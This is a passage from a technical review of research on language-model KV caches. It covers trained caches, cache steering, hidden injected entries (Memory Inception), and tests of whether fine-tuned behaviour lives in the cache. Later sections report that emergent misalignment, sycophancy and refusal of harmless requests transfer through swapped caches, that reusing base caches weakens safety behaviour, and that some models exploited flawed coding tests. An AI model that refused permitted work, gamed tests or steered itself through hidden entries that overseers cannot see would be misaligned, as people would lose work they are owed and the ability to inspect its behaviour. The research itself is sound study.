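Laguna and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss, which includes only conversations about the document and so doesn't penalise cache entries for affecting other answers. A related result suggests that the cache format isn't the main cause. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to read a text and produce a LoRA adapter for it, again using only questions about the text. With an adapter made from an unrelated book chapter, the model scored 0.126 on factual questions, compared with 0.175 for the unmodified model with that chapter in its prompt.

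Two remedies worked well for cartridges. One adds general conversations to the training data and trains the cartridge to match the answers the model gives without any document. Results improved a good deal when these conversations made up just 1% of the training tokens. A 5% share reduced accuracy on the document little or not at all, but large shares did reduce it. The other remedy is a router that leaves the cache unchanged and compares each new question with the ten most similar training questions. If the average similarity is too low, the router removes the cache before the model answers. It kept the cache for more than 90% of relevant questions and removed it for more than 90% of unrelated ones.

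### Combining and updating caches

Several cartridges can go into one prompt, but they may interfere with one another. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs trained separately on company reports. On questions that needed both reports, the pair did better than either cartridge alone or a shortened text. Hardalov and colleagues joined 20 cartridges for patient records, and accuracy fell from 73.6% with only the right cartridge to 26.0% with all 20, below the 37.5% the model scored with no record.

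Shepard tested sizes in between and found one mechanical cause. Each cartridge has its own start-token entry, which acts as an attention sink.

| Caches joined | Accuracy lost | Lost with one start token kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 16.9 points | 10.6 points |
| 8 | 26.3 points | 12.5 points |

The losses for two caches were too small to distinguish from chance. Extra start tokens can cause losses by drawing attention away from the relevant entries. If each start token has a mass of 4 and the relevant entries have a combined mass of 1, those entries get 1/5 of the attention with one start token and 1/33 with eight. Removing an ordinary entry instead made no difference, and removing every start token made the model choose the same option for all 160 questions.

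Training the caches together can prevent most of the remaining loss. Hardalov and colleagues loaded other documents' caches beside the right one in a quarter of their training examples. When training included up to 20 caches, accuracy was 79.0% with the right cache alone and 77.8% with all 20. Shepard tried a similar method, drawing 30% of each cache's conversations from other records, but joining eight caches still lowered the score by 22.5 points. The difference may be that Hardalov and colleagues' training adjusts all the loaded caches at once, so each can learn to interfere less when another is needed.

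Updating a single cache is also hard. Shepard added 13 patient records one at a time, each time continuing from the previous cache. Training only on the new record gave a final accuracy of 37.5%, hardly better than the 35.0% of a cache that was never updated. Mixing in half of the earlier training data gave 51.8%. Training a cache from scratch gave 46.4% and took about twice as much computation. The test couldn't reliably detect differences of less than 10 points, so the updated cache may not be better than the one trained from scratch.

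### Generating the entries directly

Training a cache for each document is slow, so some researchers train a network once to produce the entries in a single pass. In *Still* (O'Neill, Sandomirsky and colleagues, 2026), the network reads a document's full cache and outputs a much smaller one. Given 256,000 tokens of text, a Qwen3 model answered 40.7% of questions correctly using a cache 100 times smaller, compared with 55% using the full cache and 22% with no text.

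Rotary position encoding complicates this, because a network that mixes keys from different positions can cancel out what they have in common. In the extreme case, a pair of numbers and the same pair rotated by 180° average to zero. O'Neill and colleagues found such mixing unstable, so their system undoes the rotation before the network reads the keys and rotates the new keys afterwards.

Charakorn and colleagues found a similar effect when they adapted their network to produce the equivalent of 20 cache entries instead of a LoRA adapter. The task was to store a four-digit number hidden in a text so that Qwen3-4B could report it. The training texts had at most 256 tokens, divided into up to eight chunks. In the tests, each chunk could have 1,024 tokens, so eight chunks covered about 8,000 tokens.

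When the network produced the final keys itself, accuracy began to fall at about 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply beyond 8,000. When its keys passed through the model's own normalisation and rotation, accuracy stayed high at much greater lengths. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the first version had to learn to imitate the rotation, and had not been trained to do so for a ninth chunk. They added normalisation and rotation together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also used the same question throughout, which is far easier than preparing a cache for questions that aren't known in advance.

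## Can changes to cached keys and values steer behaviour?

Trained caches supply the content of a document. Researchers have also changed cached keys and values to influence how a model writes, such as its tone or how much reasoning it shows. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, did this with GPT-2. A list of words or a small classifier scored how well the text fitted an attribute such as "negative", and they moved the cached keys and values in the direction that raised the score:

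change ← change + step size · gradient of log p(attribute | cache + change)

"Plug and Play Language Models" steers a model by updating its cached keys and values 3 to 10 times before each new token. It changes only the cache because earlier text can affect later predictions only through it. An extra term in the updates keeps the predictions close to those of the unmodified model, so that the text stays fluent. When steered towards negative sentiment, the model continued "The potato" with "is a pretty bad idea". The method is slow, since each new token requires several forward and backward passes through the model.

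### Steering with a single addition

Later methods work out the change in advance. They use a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour. It is usually the average difference between two sets of prompts. In activation steering, the usual version, researchers add the vector to the residual stream, typically at every new token. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, add it to the cache once instead. They call this cache steering, and they used it to make small models reason step by step before answering:

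1. Write pairs of prompts with the same worked examples and the same final question. In one prompt of each pair the examples include reasoning steps, and in the other they give only the answers.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record the keys and values at the last token, in every layer.
3. Subtract the keys and values of the answer-only prompt from those of the reasoning prompt, and average the differences over all pairs.
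4. Process a new prompt and add these averages, each multiplied by a coefficient, to the last token's cache entry in all layers.
5. Generate the answer without further changes.

Step 4 needs an extra token because the model produces its first prediction when it processes the last prompt token, and a later edit can't change that prediction. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as a line break, and edit the entry before it. The model then uses the edited entry when it processes the line break and produces the prediction.

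A cache edit doesn't compound the way repeated activation steering can. Activation steering at one layer changes all the later layers at that token, along with the cache entries computed there. The next token attends to those changed entries and also has the vector added to it, so the effect of a slightly too strong vector can build up until the text degenerates. In cache steering, the edited entry belongs to a token the model has already processed. Adding a vector to that token's value at layer 5 does not change its value at layer 6, so every layer can be edited without the additions accumulating. The edit's effects can still spread, because each new token attends to the edited entry, and this influences the entry that the new token adds to the cache.

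The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B on school science questions (ARC-Challenge), school mathematics (GSM8K) and two tests of common sense. The prompt in the third column was "Let's think step by step".

| Benchmark | Unmodified | Prompt | Activation steering | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 74.3% | 77.1% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| GSM8K | 68.5% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 67.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.3% | 72.6% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
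| PIQA | 69.4% | 76.9% | 72.3% | 73.3% |

Belitsky and colleagues tested six models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters on these benchmarks. Cache steering beat the unmodified model in 20 of the 24 comparisons when the models always chose the most likely token, but in only 14 when they sampled. It beat the step-by-step prompt in 13 of 24. On Llama-3.1-70B, it raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 40.4% to 45.0%, the same increase as the prompt produced.

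The vector mainly makes answers longer and more explicit, which helps only if the model was not already reasoning. With it, Llama-3.2-3B wrote 301 tokens per answer on ARC-Challenge instead of 190, but only 179 instead of 171 on GSM8K. Belitsky and colleagues suggest that models have learned to reason on problems like those in GSM8K without being told to.

They also made vectors from five styles of reasoning and tested them on 20 questions with the smallest model. The vector for numbered steps produced that format in 95% of answers, but the vector for labelled premises and inferences produced its format in only 15%. A third vector made some answers repeat the word "Strategy:" in a loop, probably because it was too strong.

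With cache steering, generation was about as fast as without steering, at roughly 10 milliseconds per token compared with 15 for activation steering. The influence of a single edited entry could fade in a long context, but the benchmarks use short questions and don't test this.

### Why change the values and not the keys?

Belitsky and colleagues set the key coefficient to zero in nearly all their benchmark runs, so those results come almost entirely from changed values. Pustovit also chose to change only the values, after adding a difference to both keys and values at full strength left only 27% of the model's outputs coherent. Adding it to values alone caused no such damage.

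Pustovit attributes this to rotary position encoding, which rotates each key by an angle that depends on its position but leaves values unrotated. Suppose the same content occurs at two positions whose angles differ by 90°, and two numbers in its key are (1, 0) before rotation. If the cached keys are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), subtracting the second from the first gives (1, −1). The values at the two positions are equal, so their difference is zero. A steering vector made from keys can therefore contain differences in position as well as in content.

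The rotation may not explain all of the damage. It applies equally to both tokens if they are at the same position, and a researcher could undo it before subtracting. Models also tolerate errors in keys less well than errors in values, though small changes to keys can be harmless. When Belitsky and colleagues varied the key coefficient from 0 to 0.4 on Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy changed little and was highest at 0.3. Repeating Pustovit's test with the rotation undone would show how much of the damage the rotation causes.

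Multiplying a key avoids the problem, since rotating a vector and then lengthening it gives the same result as lengthening it first. The method in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) multiplies the cached keys of an instruction by a factor of at least 1 and leaves the values unchanged. With a factor of 1.5, an attention score of 2 becomes 3 and a score of −2 becomes −3. This strengthens a head's existing tendency to attend to the instruction or ignore it, but adds no new content.

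### Steering code through the middle layers

Pustovit used value-only steering to make models write more defensive code, with error handling and checks on inputs. The vector came from 30 pairs of code examples, one careful and one sloppy, with the same structure and variable names:

new values = old values + α · (values for careful code − values for sloppy code)

The score counts defensive patterns on a scale from 0 to 9, averaged over 15 coding tasks. The table shows the results when Pustovit changed only some layers, with α set to 2.0 for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama.

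| Layers changed | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| First third | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Middle third | 1.93 | 2.27 |
| Last third | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| All | 1.93 | 2.47 |
| None, with the examples in the prompt | 3.67 | 3.80 |

The middle third of the layers produced all of the improvement on Qwen and 80% of it on Llama. Pustovit doesn't explain why. Later tokens may read most stored content in these layers, since Wu and Shomali's readers also recovered values mainly from the middle of the network. Values in the last third reach the residual stream when few layers remain to act on them.

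Steering improved scores by 43% as much as the prompt did on both models. But these scores are noisy. In another experiment with Qwen at the same strength, the defensive vector scored only 1.27. Too much steering can also ruin the output. At α = 3, only 20% of Qwen's programs were valid code, although all of Llama's were.

Steering a model's style can also interfere with its use of facts in the same cache. Pustovit loaded passages that answered 200 questions into Qwen's cache and steered the model towards formal writing. Accuracy stayed at 72–73% for steering strengths (α) up to 0.7, while the average answer grew from 35 words to 45. At α = 2, accuracy fell to 40.5%.

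### Caches that no text could produce

Pustovit states that no text would produce the altered cache, but doesn't prove it. The claim does hold for steering that changes only the values, assuming that no two tokens share a first-layer key. A first-layer key depends only on the token and its position, so only the original text would produce the unchanged keys, and that text would produce the original values, not the altered ones.

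*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a related result for vectors added to the residual stream. A model with a limited context has finitely many possible prompts, so prompts can produce only finitely many internal vectors. Adding a steering vector almost surely gives a vector outside this set. Someone could design a steering vector to match another prompt's internal vector at one position, but the two runs would almost surely differ at the next.

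They also searched for matching prompts on three models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Choosing the token with the closest vector at each position usually recovered the original prompt, which led to unsteered answers. Prompts with 32 or 64 examples of the desired behaviour produced that behaviour, but moved the internal vectors further from the steered ones. A prompt and a steering vector can therefore lead to similar output through different internal states.

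An exact match is a demanding standard, though. In exact arithmetic, adding 0.001 to a single cached value would also give a cache that no text produces, and the model would probably behave as before. Mishra and colleagues don't establish how close a prompt could come to an exact match. Their result means that no text is exactly equivalent to the altered cache, which is also true of most learned prefixes. It doesn't mean that steering can produce behaviour that prompts can't, since ordinary examples in the prompt made Pustovit's models write more defensive code than steering did.

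### Hidden text for selected heads

In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) insert new entries into the cache instead of changing existing ones. They run the model on a written reminder, such as a description of a personality, and use the resulting residual vectors to compute and store keys and values for a few layers. The reminder never appears in the visible text, but during generation selected heads attend to its stored entries as well as to the conversation. All other heads attend only to the conversation.

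Liu and colleagues choose the heads by measuring, on sample prompts, how much better each head's queries match the reminder than they match a contrasting text. They keep the best heads in each layer and then the best layers. They store the keys before rotation, so the reminder behaves as if it were always at the current position.

Liu and colleagues also change how attention is divided between the reminder and the conversation. Ordinarily a reminder loses influence as the conversation grows, because attention sums exp(s) over all the conversation's entries, where s is an entry's score. They avoid this by averaging exp(s) over each group instead. A reminder entry with a score of 2 then gets 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88 of the attention beside text entries that score 0, whether there are 3 of them or 3,000. Their software for Qwen3 approximates this by giving the conversation one artificial score. In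 two examples they traced, the selected heads gave 91% of their attention to the reminder, leaving little for the conversation.

The next table compares this method with putting the same guidance in the prompt and with activation steering. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Model | Prompt | Activation steering | Memory Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.645 | 0.185 | 0.775 |
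| Personality questionnaire | Qwen3-30B | 0.355 | 0.115 | 0.270 |
| Personality in free writing | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.524 | −0.874 | −0.602 |
| Personality in free writing | Qwen3-30B | 0.260 | −0.926 | 0.440 |
| Change of style in a conversation | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.178 | 1.554 | 1.516 |
| Change of style in a conversation | Qwen3-30B | 0.438 | 0.526 | 0.816 |
| University physics | Qwen3-30B | 75.4% | not tested | 76.9% |
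| Applied mathematics (HARDMath) | Qwen3-30B | 67.3% | not tested | 63.8% |

The personality scores subtract unwanted changes in other traits from the change in the intended one. On Qwen's questionnaire, the prompt moved the intended trait by 0.88 points and the others by 0.525, while Memory Inception moved them by 0.40 and 0.130. Memory Inception was more selective, but it scored lower overall because it moved the intended trait too little. In free writing, the unsteered models scored −0.98 and −0.81, so the negative scores for Llama are still improvements.

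In the conversation test, the user asked for a new style partway through. The "prompt" column shows results for an instruction given only at the start, while Memory Inception's guidance was updated. Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the visible instruction on Qwen when the requested style changed. This scored an average of 0.84 across the 18 combinations of style and conversation length, compared with 0.75 for Memory Inception. The hidden entries also lowered the quality of Qwen's replies from 8.54 to 7.75 out of 10. In the longest conversations where the requested style changed from dismissive to anxious, quality fell from 8.52 to 3.98.

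In the physics and mathematics tests, the reminder was general problem-solving advice. Memory Inception was the best method in 10 of 12 physics comparisons. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues also count HARDMath as a win over prompting, but their results show that Memory Inception scored 3.5 percentage points below prompting there. It still beat the unmodified model, which scored 60.8%.

Results were also mixed in long contexts. Liu and colleagues placed 8,000 to 24,000 tokens of text in an opposing style before the conversation. On Qwen, Memory Inception maintained the hardest styles better than the prompt. On Llama, the prompt was better on average, and for a dismissive style after 24,000 tokens, the prompt scored 8.45 out of 10 and Memory Inception scored 3.92. The clearest benefit is lower storage, since the inserted entries took up 6 to 118 times less space than the same guidance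 in the prompt.

### What each method adds, where and how often

| | Cache steering | Value-only steering | Memory Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it adds | An average difference, mostly to values | A difference between two sets of values | New keys and values computed from text |
| Where | One prompt position, in all layers | The prompt's cached values, in all layers or the middle third | Separate entries for selected layers and heads |
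| How often | Once, after prefill | Once, when preparing the cache | Built once, then combined with ordinary attention at every step |

The first two methods change what existing entries pass on to later tokens. Unless they also change the keys, they don't change how strongly later tokens attend to those entries. Memory Inception adds new entries that attention heads can attend to depending on the query, so the same reminder can affect one query strongly and another weakly. It also needs special attention code at every step, whereas the other two methods work with ordinary generation once the cache is ready.

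Activation steering can also work largely through the cache. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes trained vectors that act on the residual stream at only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt. The vectors influence the answer mainly through the keys and values the model computes at those tokens. Limiting steering to these tokens cut its computational overhead by a factor of 37.

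### Does successful steering show what the cache normally represents?

A vector can change behaviour without resembling anything the model normally computes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tests this in the residual stream with function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. For English-to-Spanish translation, the researchers added such a vector to prompts whose examples paired words with the wrong translations. If the vector recreated the model's natural state, it should have worked when scaled to the size of the natural difference between a correct prompt and a mismatched one.

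A steering vector as large as the typical natural difference did very little. The vectors that worked were 77 times that size for a Qwen model converting verbs to the past tense and 26 times that size for a Llama model translating. Copying the natural vector at the same layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of copying it at that layer and all later ones. A plausible reason is that the last token normally keeps attending to the examples through the cache in later layers, so its vector contains little information about the task at an early layer. The researchers had selected both settings because steering worked well there, so the sizes may not be typical.

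Value-only steering looks more natural by this measure. At α = 1, where the added vector is the size of the actual difference between careful and sloppy code, value-only steering produced 40% of its best improvement on Qwen and 53% on Llama. This suggests that cached values normally carry some information about coding style. It is less certain what the vector represents. On Llama, a vector for well-documented code raised the defensive score to 1.93, while the defensive vector raised it to 1.87 in the same experiment. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular, so different directions can produce the same behaviour.

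Copying complete cache entries gives further evidence about which layers affect style. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B to play a terse nurse, but at every step replaced some of its keys and values with those from a run in which it played an anxious novice programmer. Replacing layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 of the novice's typical phrases per 100 words, while replacing layers 1 to 8 produced almost none. Overwriting cached entries in later layers can also change what a model writes while its prompt stays the same.

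The copied early values necessarily matched the novice's closely, but they didn't change the character. An entry can therefore be natural and still have little effect on the behaviour. The test covered one pair of characters and one question, with ten answers of at most 50 tokens. The copied entries also included those for words the novice had already produced, so part of the effect may come from that text rather than the role.

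A better test is whether later computation uses the changed state correctly. In the state-tracking task described earlier, editing the stored state directly led the model to the right next state 80% of the time, and a function vector did so 64% of the time. But at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the directions that held the state, so the two edits reached similar answers in different ways. Belitsky et al. and Pustovit measured only the text their models produced, so their results don't show whether the edits changed a state the model normally uses or pushed the model towards the same output by another route.

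## Does fine-tuned behaviour sit in the cache or the weights?

Fine-tuning can change a model's answer in two ways. The new weights produce different keys and values while the model reads the prompt, and they also change how it processes each token of the answer. To separate these effects, Loos and Eberle ran a base model on its fine-tuned version's cache, and the fine-tuned version on the base model's cache.

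### Twelve tasks, swapped in both directions

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, separately for each of 12 tasks. The tasks fall into three groups:

- Conventions: answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step even when told to give only the final number.
- Dispositions: agreeing with a user's false claims (sycophancy), and giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. The second effect is known as emergent misalignment.
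- Skills: extracting records in JSON format, parsing sentences into labelled trees, and transcribing the pronunciation of Georgian and Hungarian words.

Loos and Eberle copied the cache at three levels. The first covered every prompt token except the last, the second covered the whole prompt, and the third also covered the answer as it grew, so both models had to process every new token. Even at the third level, the recipient used its own weights to compute each query and choose each token.

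Conventions mostly moved with the cache. The base model adopted them when it had the fine-tuned model's entries, and the fine-tuned model lost them when it had the base model's. Writing in lower case was a partial exception, since the base Qwen2.5 adopted it in only about 48% of its answers.

Dispositions also transferred with the cache, but often only when the copied entries included the last prompt token or the answer. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers to 7.2% of open-ended questions, compared with 0% for the base model. When the base model used the fine-tuned model's cache for the whole text, its rate rose to 4.8%, a recovery of 0.67. The exact recovery is uncertain because these rates are so low.

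Skills mostly did not move, although the base model picked up some of the pronunciation tasks.

### Sufficient, relied upon, both or neither

Patching the fine-tuned model's cache into the base model tests whether that cache is enough to produce the behaviour. Patching the base model's cache into the fine-tuned model tests whether the fine-tuned model relies on its own cache.

| Fine-tuned cache is sufficient | Fine-tuned model relies on it | Where the behaviour arises | Examples |
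|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | In the cache | German, refusal, lower case, sycophancy, misalignment, step-by-step reasoning on Qwen |
| Yes | No | Cache or weights, either being enough | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
| No | Yes | Cache and weights together | Misalignment on Qwen when the last prompt token is not patched |
| No | No | In the weights | JSON, parsing, pronunciation |

"Weights" here means the fine-tuned weights at work during the answer, since the same weights also produced the fine-tuned cache.

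Whether a behaviour moves with the cache may depend on whether the base model already has the ability. An ordinary instruction can get the base model to follow any of the conventions, but the parsing skill requires 117 labels for a speaker's intent and 77 for details, which appear only in the training data. Step-by-step reasoning fits this reading. It could count as a skill, but the base models already had it, and it moved with the cache. Petrov and colleagues similarly found that learned prefixes were better at eliciting existing skills than at teaching new ones.

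Some of the evidence on skills is also hard to interpret because the patch disrupted the output. When the fine-tuned models parsed sentences over the base model's cache for the whole text, 17–41% of their answers ended in loops, such as the same label repeated. A low score on this task therefore doesn't show that the model reverted to the base model's behaviour. Loops were rare in the other tasks. Sun and colleagues saw a milder disruption when they swapped the nurse's cache for the novice's. Replacing all layers produced 24.8 of the novice's typical phrases per 100 words, more than replacing only the middle layers, but the text became more repetitive.

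### A few tokens carry most of the change

To find which entries matter, Loos and Eberle extended the patch one token at a time and measured how close the recipient's predictions were to those of each model:

proximity = D(base) / [D(base) + D(fine-tuned)]

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched model's next-token probabilities and those of the model in brackets. Proximity is 0 if the predictions match the base model's and 1 if they match the fine-tuned model's. If D(base) is 0.3 and D(fine-tuned) is 0.1, proximity is 0.75. Divergences of 3 and 1 also give 0.75, although the predictions then resemble neither model's, so the measure can't replace checking the answers themselves.

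On Qwen2.5, proximity to the fine-tuned model rose early for several conventions and two of the misalignment tasks, at certain tokens of the system prompt and the chat template (the fixed tokens that mark who is speaking and where the answer begins). The user's words added little, but the template tokens just before the answer caused another rise, moderate for most conventions and large for dispositions. Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in these tests, and almost all of the shift for conventions and dispositions came from the template tokens after the user's request.

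These tokens were the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can write a behaviour into positions the model sees consistently, much like a learned steering vector.

*The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model's answers on unrelated subjects misaligned, spreads through tokens that all prompts share. As Loos and Eberle describe the experiment, Zhao, Wu and colleagues replaced the cache entries of misaligned fine-tuned models with the base model's at every position before the user's question. This restored aligned answers. The same patch made a model trained to answer tersely write long answers again.

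Cache entries before a question can't depend on it, so a change stored there is present even when the question has nothing to do with the training data. The researchers also penalised changes to the keys and values at template positions during training, which reduced the unwanted spread to unrelated questions.

The position of the shared tokens may also affect how far a behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models under 15 system prompts to show behaviours such as mentioning goblins in every answer. Some models mentioned goblins only under the prompt used in training, while others did so under most prompts. The researchers replaced the residual vectors at one layer with those from before fine-tuning. In models with the narrow habit, this had more effect at the system prompt and the tokens that introduce the user's turn, while in models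 with the broad habit it had more effect at the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn, which are the same under every system prompt.

That comparison is less direct evidence about the cache because the last of those introductory tokens also produces the start of the answer, so replacing its vector can change the answer directly. The patching results cover only two behaviours, goblins and exploiting flawed tests in coding tasks.

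### The result depends on how the model was trained

Loos and Eberle used a LoRA learning rate of 10⁻⁵ in their main experiments. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and it strongly affects whether the fine-tuned model relies on its cache. They tested this mainly on Qwen2.5 fine-tuned to answer in German, replacing the cache entries for every prompt token except the last with the base model's. After this replacement, models trained at rates up to 10⁻⁵ stopped answering in German. The model trained at 10⁻⁴ still answered in German 64% of the time, and the one trained at 2 · 10⁻⁴ did so 86% of the time.

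Full fine-tuning showed the same pattern at learning rates about eight times lower. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 60–62% of answers over the base model's cache were in German, rising to 97% at 3 · 10⁻⁵. The finding that the behaviour is in the cache therefore depends partly on gentle training.

Results were more stable in the other direction. With the cache of a LoRA model, the base model answered in German 78–97% of the time at every learning rate up to 2 · 10⁻⁴. But with the cache of a model fully fine-tuned at 3 · 10⁻⁵, it answered in German only 21% of the time, although the fine-tuned model itself almost always did. Misalignment also transferred poorly after full fine-tuning. With the whole prompt patched, at most 1% of the base model's answers were misaligned, compared with 5–8% for the fully fine-tuned models.

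Where a skill is stored depends on how the model is trained. Trained prefixes can carry reasoning ability in the cache while the model's weights stay frozen. *ICaRus* (2026) instead puts the skill in the weights. It treats the model as two parts, one that writes the cache and one that predicts tokens from it, and fine-tunes only the second. Loos and Eberle report that this matches ordinary fine-tuning on the tasks tested. Their own result therefore describes where standard fine-tuning tends to put skills, and they say it is not a limit on what a cache can hold.

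### Which layers can another model reuse?

Services often run several fine-tuned versions of one model on the same text, and could save time by computing the cache once and sharing it. *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on eight pairs of models, each pair with a shared ancestor. When one model used the other's cache for the whole prompt, its score on HotpotQA fell by more than half in most pairs.

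Liu and colleagues replaced the cache in one layer at a time and found that this lowered the score by more than 10% for only about 11% of layers. These critical layers differed between pairs of models but stayed much the same from one text to another, so a system can identify them in advance.

Recomputing only the critical layers can cause more error than recomputing a continuous range that includes them. To recompute the keys and values of layer 16, the receiving model needs the residual vectors that enter that layer, which it doesn't have if it skipped the layers below. DroidSpeak takes them from the other model, which introduces an error that passes to the layers above. In one pair, the critical layers were 16–18, 20 and 25–27. Recomputing only these means taking residual vectors from the other model three times, while recomputing all the layers from 16 to 27 means taking them once, and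 gave a much smaller error. Across the pairs, DroidSpeak made prefill 1.7 to 3.1 times faster with little loss of quality.

Losses are smaller when the receiving model processes the question itself. In *KVShareArena*, Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a cache of the documents from its own base model. Its HotpotQA score fell from 0.559 to 0.484, but only to 0.527 with a cache from another fine-tuned version. The model pairs differ from those in DroidSpeak, but the smaller losses fit the finding that the last tokens of the prompt matter a great deal. However, scores fell by up to 0.32 when the cache came from a model with the same architecture but a separate pretraining run.

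For LoRA models, *LRAgent* (2026) shares the part of the cache that comes from the base weights and stores each adapter's small contribution separately. Average accuracy fell by at most 0.7%. Sharing the base model's cache without the adapters' contributions is less certain to work. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tried this with one adapter for answering questions and one for arithmetic. Sharing cut the wait for the first token by a factor of about 16 on 8,000-token texts, but the tests could not establish that quality stayed the same.

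### When a new version reads an old cache

*Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026) tested much larger models, with 30 to 750 billion parameters. Each updated model received its predecessor's cache for a long list of records, then processed a question asking for one value. The table shows accuracy with 32,000 tokens of records. The last column gives the share of the updated model's correct answers that became wrong with the old cache.

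| Update | Own cache | Old cache | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 86% | 91% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 98% | 98% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 55% | 13% | 78% |

In the third row, 13 of 49 correct answers became wrong with the old cache and 24 wrong answers became correct, so an improved average can hide many changes. For the update in the second row, the old cache still gave 61% accuracy at 512,000 tokens, compared with 66% for the model's own cache.

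Tao and colleagues also gave the cache of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to its base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. With its own cache, the base model usually restated the question and scored 0%. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash's cache for 2,000 tokens of text, it scored 91.15%. An answer counted as correct only if it began with the requested value, and the copied text included the instruction to return only that value. The base model may therefore have been able to find the values all along, and the cache may have transferred only a convention about how to answer, as in the smaller LoRA models.

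An old cache can also change an answer after its first word. When asked which of two bands was still together, Flash-0731 answered only "Switchfoot", but with its predecessor's cache it answered "Switchfoot is still together". On one set of questions that require linking facts, 29% of answers began with the same token under both caches but differed later, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 54.7 with the old cache.

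### Safety behaviour can be lost the same way

Most tests of shared caches measure accuracy, which can stay high while other behaviour changes. *To Cache or Not to Cache* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined safety. According to Loos and Eberle, most of the instruction-tuned models it tested became more harmful when given the caches of their own base models, and the reused values mattered more than the reused keys.

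Here the base model's cache weakened a protective behaviour that fine-tuning had added, whereas in the piggyback experiment it removed a harmful one. In Loos and Eberle's refusal task, models trained to refuse harmless requests also mostly stopped refusing when they ran over the base model's cache. However, that task used light LoRA training, and at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ the refusals persisted in every answer. How much safety a commercial model would lose could therefore depend on how heavily its developers trained it.

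## Can a model detect changes to its own cache?

Researchers who alter or replace a model's cache usually judge the effect from the model's output. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, instead asked the model whether anyone had altered it. If its answers track the alteration, that could support any of three increasingly strong claims: that the cached entries carry a trace of the change, that the answer depends on this trace, or that the model knows something about its own state.

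### Planting a concept in the first turn

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers:

1. Make a steering vector for a concept such as "bread", from pairs of prompts that ask the model to talk about bread or about anything.
2. Add the vector to the residual stream in layers 21–42 while the model processes a first user message and a fixed reply. The message explains that a researcher injects a "thought" into the model on half of the trials.
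3. Stop adding the vector, but keep the cache.
4. Append a second message asking whether the model detects an injected thought, and begin its answer with "The answer is".
5. Read the probability that the next token is "yes".

The visible text is the same with and without the injection, so the model can't infer the change from anything it wrote. The vector also doesn't act directly on the tokens that produce the answer. But the altered entries stay in the cache, where every later token can attend to them, and any difference in the answer has to come through those entries.

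Averaged over nine concepts, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the first message that explained how a model's earlier internal states remain available through the cache and included the abstract of a paper on introspection. With this document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. With equal weight on trials with and without an injection, accuracy was (39.9 + 99.2) / 2 = 69.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

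When the researchers applied the logit lens to the injected runs, the probability of "yes" at the answer position approached 100% around layers 58–62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The model's output therefore understates the information that reaches that position.

### A general push towards "yes"?

Steering might make a model less certain of everything. *Introspection or confusion?* argues that this explains most of the effect in small models. When a model firmly answers "no", noise tends to bring the scores of "yes" and "no" closer together, whatever the question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore asked the model other questions after the same injections. The table shows the largest change for each type of question across the documents they tried.

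| Question | Largest change in "yes" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Whether the model detects an injected thought | 39.1 |
| Common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids | 25.8 |
| Debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza | 8.0 |
| Questions with a clear answer | under 0.2 |

The clear questions are a weaker control than they seem. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of about 4.4 in log-odds. The same shift would raise a 0.001% probability of "yes" to only about 0.08%, which would look like no change.

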